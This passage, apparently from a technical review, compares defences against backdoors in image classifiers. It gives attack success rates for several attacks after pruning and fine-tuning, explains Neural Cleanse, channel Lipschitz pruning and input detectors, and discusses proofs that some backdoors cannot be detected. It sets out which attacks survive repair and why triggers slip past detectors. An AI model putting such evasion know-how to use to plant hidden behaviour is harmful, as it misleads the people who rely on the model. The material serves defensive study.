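| Judges a whole model | Neural Cleanse, Tabor, FeatureRE, Unicorn, BTI-DBF | only a new attack by Xu and colleagues |
| Flags an input at run time | SCALE-UP, IBD-PSC | 3 of the 12, and the new attack |
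| Finds poisoned training images | CT | BadNets, a relative of Adap-Blend, and the new attack |
| Repairs a model by pruning | FP, ANP, CLP, RNP | all 12, and the new attack |
| Repairs a model by further training | plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, FST, BTI-DBF(U) | all 12, and the new attack |

The full comparison is therefore 12 attacks against nine repair methods, on CIFAR-10 alone. Xu and colleagues rely mostly on earlier papers for the claim that the older attacks evade other kinds of defence.

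They measured accuracy on clean images and the attack success rate before and after each repair. An attack counted as surviving if it still succeeded on more than 60% of triggered images. Most repair methods used clean images amounting to 1% of the training set, but fine-pruning (FP) used 5% and CLP used none.

### Neural Cleanse and the study's vocabulary

Xu and colleagues' term "input-space defence" can mislead because it covers both tests that accept or reject an input and Neural Cleanse, which judges a model and needs no suspect input. Neural Cleanse belongs to the family of trigger-reconstruction methods, which did well in TrojAI.

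Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), start from the fact that a trigger works on images of every class. A backdoored model therefore has a shortcut, because one small change moves almost any image into the target class. The defender takes each class in turn and searches for the smallest patch that sends images of all the other classes there. The altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

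where Δ is the pattern and the mask m sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, it is probably the attacker's target.

The method judges whether a patch is much smaller than the rest by its anomaly index, which is the gap between the patch's size and the median size, divided by a measure of spread. According to *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022), this measure is the median absolute deviation, which a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose the median patch covers 60 pixels, the spread is 12 and one class needs only 18 pixels. The anomaly index for that class is (60 − 18)/12 = 3.5, well above the usual cut-off of 2.

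*Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes an index above 2 as a 95% chance that the model is an outlier. This overstates the chance when there are many classes. If patch sizes followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of classes would fall that far below the median by chance, so a clean model with 43 classes would have about one such class.

Like other reconstruction methods, Neural Cleanse can find a patch that no attacker planted. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a reconstructed patch that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned, and another that looked like an aeroplane and made the model output "airplane". The search is also slow when there are many classes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives a search time of 5.2 hours for a face-recognition model with 1,286 classes.

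"Parameter-space defence" is also a confusing term. In the study it covers pruning and fine-tuning, which change a model without first testing whether it has a backdoor. Most of these methods run clean images through the network, and only CLP works from the weights alone.

### Results of repairing the models

The table shows the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for four of the nine repair methods. ANP prunes neurons that set off the backdoor when noise disturbs their weights. CLP prunes parts of the network that look unusually sensitive. FT-SAM is a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights.

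| Attack | No repair | ANP | CLP | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 1.1 | 49.0 | 44.0 | 2.8 |
| Blend | 100 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 99.6 | 1.7 |
| WaNet | 99.4 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IAD | 97.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| AdvDoor | 100 | 28.8 | 6.1 | 68.7 | 1.2 |
| Bpp | 99.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| LC | 100 | 24.4 | 0.4 | 88.5 | 1.9 |
| Narcissus | 99.6 | 49.2 | 97.8 | 92.9 | 24.0 |
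| Adap-Blend | 99.7 | 67.7 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 22.4 |
| SSDT | 90.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| DFST | 100 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| DFBA | 100 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 5.2 |

Across all nine methods, the attack success rate fell below 60% in 84 of 108 cases and below 10% in 58. The 60% threshold is lenient, since a trigger that works half the time is still useful to an attacker. FT-SAM was the most reliable method. It reduced the success rate of every attack to 24% or less and lowered clean accuracy by 0.5 to 3 percentage points.

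Several attacks with inconspicuous triggers were among the easiest to remove. After pruning, the average success rate was 2.6% for WaNet, 0.8% for IAD and 7.4% for Bpp, compared with 34% for BadNets and 40% for Blend. Xu and colleagues suggest that when an attack changes the pixels less, the network must react more strongly to the change for the attack to work, and that a strong reaction is easier to find and remove.

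A defender would have trouble telling a good repair from a bad one, because without the trigger they can usually measure only clean accuracy. The researchers had the triggers, so they could also measure the attack success rate after each repair. On the network with the Blend backdoor, BTI-DBF(U) left clean accuracy at 91.9%, but the trigger still worked every time. After FT-SAM, clean accuracy was 92.5% and the trigger worked 1.7% of the time.

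The repair methods worked less well on ImageNet200, where three of them were tested against eight of the attacks. FT-SAM again brought five attacks down to about 2% or less, but AdvDoor still succeeded 98.9% of the time, Narcissus 83.4% and SSDT 76.0%. AdvDoor stayed above 60% against all three methods, so the finding that every attack fails against at least one repair method holds for CIFAR-10 but not for this larger dataset.

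Part of the difference may come from a change to FT-SAM. Its default settings cut clean accuracy on ImageNet200 to 46.5%, so Xu and colleagues shortened the retraining to 25 passes through the data. They consider this harmless because FT-SAM usually finished improving within 20 passes on CIFAR-10, but that is weak evidence for a larger dataset and a different network. On the traffic signs, with the same ResNet18 as on CIFAR-10, FT-SAM cut the success rates of six of the eight attacks to below 1% but left AdvDoor at 32.3% and Narcissus at 54.6%.

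### Channels that react to the trigger

To explain why repair works, Xu and colleagues looked at channels. A convolutional layer produces many feature maps, each of which responds to a different kind of pattern in the image, and each map is the output of one channel. They used a measure from Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, called the trigger-activated change, or TAC. For channel k it is

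TACₖ = (1/N) Σ ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x_trigger)‖

where Fₖ is the channel's output, x is a clean image, x_trigger is the same image with the trigger added, and the sum runs over N images. Suppose a channel's output is a single number. If adding the trigger changes it by 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3 on three images, its TAC is 0.2. If another channel's output changes by 5.0, 4.8 and 5.2, its TAC is 5.0, and that channel is probably part of the backdoor.

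In the backdoored networks, some of the 512 channels near the output had much higher TAC values than any in a clean network. Xu and colleagues then removed the channels whose TAC was above a threshold, and tried different thresholds. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, some threshold made the trigger mostly fail while clean accuracy stayed high. This is better evidence than the TAC values alone, because it shows that the backdoor depends on those channels and that the network can still classify most clean inputs correctly without them. However, a defender can't repeat the experiment, because calculating TAC requires the trigger.

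Zheng and colleagues therefore propose a substitute that needs only the weights. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest possible ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input. The exact value for a channel is hard to compute, but it can't be larger than

‖wₖ‖ · σ(W₁) · σ(W₂) · … · σ(Wₗ₋₁)

Here wₖ holds the channel's own weights, and σ(W) is the most that an earlier layer can stretch any input. Zheng and colleagues call this limit the upper bound of the channel Lipschitz constant (UCLC). A small trigger has to cause a large change in the output, so they expect the channels that carry its effect to have a high UCLC. In a ResNet18 with a BadNets backdoor, most of the channels with extreme TAC values had a high UCLC.

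The repair method CLP uses this idea. Channels in the same layer share every factor except the first, so CLP compares only that factor, which it computes from each channel's own weights. It prunes a channel if this value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's mean. With a mean of 1.0, a standard deviation of 0.2 and u = 3, it would prune any channel above 1.6.

The UCLC is an upper bound on how strongly a channel can react to any change in the image. It doesn't measure the reaction to the trigger, so a channel with a high value may help classify clean images. A backdoor that relies on many moderately sensitive channels may produce no outlier. That could be why CLP hardly affected Narcissus and Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10.

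### Repairing a model and flagging an input

These results are about repairing models. If someone submits a photograph with the trigger to a repaired model, it will probably give an ordinary answer, and the operator won't learn that anybody tried to attack it. Removing the backdoor also doesn't make the model resistant to adversarial examples.

Trigger reconstruction is one way to turn a judgement about the model into a test of inputs. Wang and colleagues record which neurons the reconstructed trigger activates, then build a filter that rejects inputs that activate the same neurons. The filter can only catch triggers similar to the reconstructed one.

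The study's two input detectors don't need a reconstructed trigger. The table shows their results against the three older attacks they were tested on.

| Attack | SCALE-UP: detected | SCALE-UP: false positives | IBD-PSC: detected | IBD-PSC: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 81.9% | 32.9% | 100% | 7.9% |
| Blend | 99.3% | 38.7% | 100% | 0.9% |
| Adap-Blend | 68.7% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 11.8% |

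Of the two, IBD-PSC performs much better on BadNets and Blend, but it misses nearly half of the Adap-Blend inputs. Its false-positive rate for BadNets is also higher than in Hou and colleagues' own tests, where it was under 2%.

### Why a trigger can pass an input detector

A detector that looks for strange images may miss a trigger, because the trigger can be something ordinary. Abbasi and colleagues list sunglasses, T-shirts, Post-it notes and reflections among the triggers that attackers have used. A clean face-recognition network would handle an unaltered photograph of a person in sunglasses normally, but an attacker can train a particular network to respond to the sunglasses. Physical triggers are less reliable than digital ones, since placement, viewpoint and image quality affect them, but they can still work under many conditions.

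Wang and colleagues judged it too hard to scan inputs for triggers, because a trigger can have any shape and the attacker can design it to escape notice. A defender who knew the trigger could search for it, but would already know about the backdoor.

The network's response can look normal too. Many detectors for adversarial examples look for an unstable answer or a large gradient. But a network with a backdoor has usually been trained to assign triggered images to the target class, and it can be at least as confident about them as about genuine members of that class. The gradients are then small, as in the small logistic model with a backdoor, and a detector that rejects images with large gradients would accept the triggered image.

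IBD-PSC instead flags inputs on which the model's confidence is unusually steady, but some attacks narrow the difference between triggered and genuine images. Its AUROC was almost 1 for BadNets and Blend but 0.873 for Adap-Blend.

### Backdoors that inspection of the weights can't find

Defences that work on the weights also have limits. Xu and colleagues designed their new attack to resist such defences, and it withstood most of those they tested.

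Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under certain assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient algorithm, even one with full access to the weights and training data. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) extended this result to pre-trained image classifiers in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*.

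Both results about weights depend on the difficulty of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. In one example, the task is to tell whether a collection of random vectors with 1,000 entries each is pure noise or varies slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only 30 of the entries. There are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 30 entries from 1,000, so trying them all would take far too long. Both results assume that no other method is fast enough either when the extra variation is weak. Nobody has proved this assumption, but researchers believe it because a fast method would also solve another problem that has long seemed intractable.

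The theorems also restrict the detector, the model and the comparison:

- The detector has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some power of the size of the problem. A detector with unlimited time could still succeed.
- The 2022 result on weights covers simple models built on random features, such as a network with one hidden layer of random weights. Most networks in use are deeper, and training has shaped their weights.
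- The 2026 result compares the backdoored model with a copy of the original that has random noise in some of its weights. It doesn't compare it with the original itself.
- That comparison needs a margin condition. The original must prefer its chosen class by enough that the noise never changes an answer, so that the noisy copy counts as clean.
- The guarantee gets stronger as the layers get wider. It doesn't say how hard detection is for one particular network of fixed size.

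In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) call the comparison with a noisy copy a strong assumption, because ordinary training doesn't produce weights with that noise. The choice of comparison matters because checking the model against a trusted copy of the original would still reveal a change, even if no efficient test can show whether the change includes a backdoor. Eggen and colleagues propose a different extension to modern networks that avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that their backdoors are undetectable.

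The theorems concern detection, so they don't rule out removing a backdoor. Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on methods that try to remove a backdoor without first finding it, such as pruning and fine-tuning. In their experiments, though, fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more in some models than in others, and they don't consider it reliable enough to use alone.
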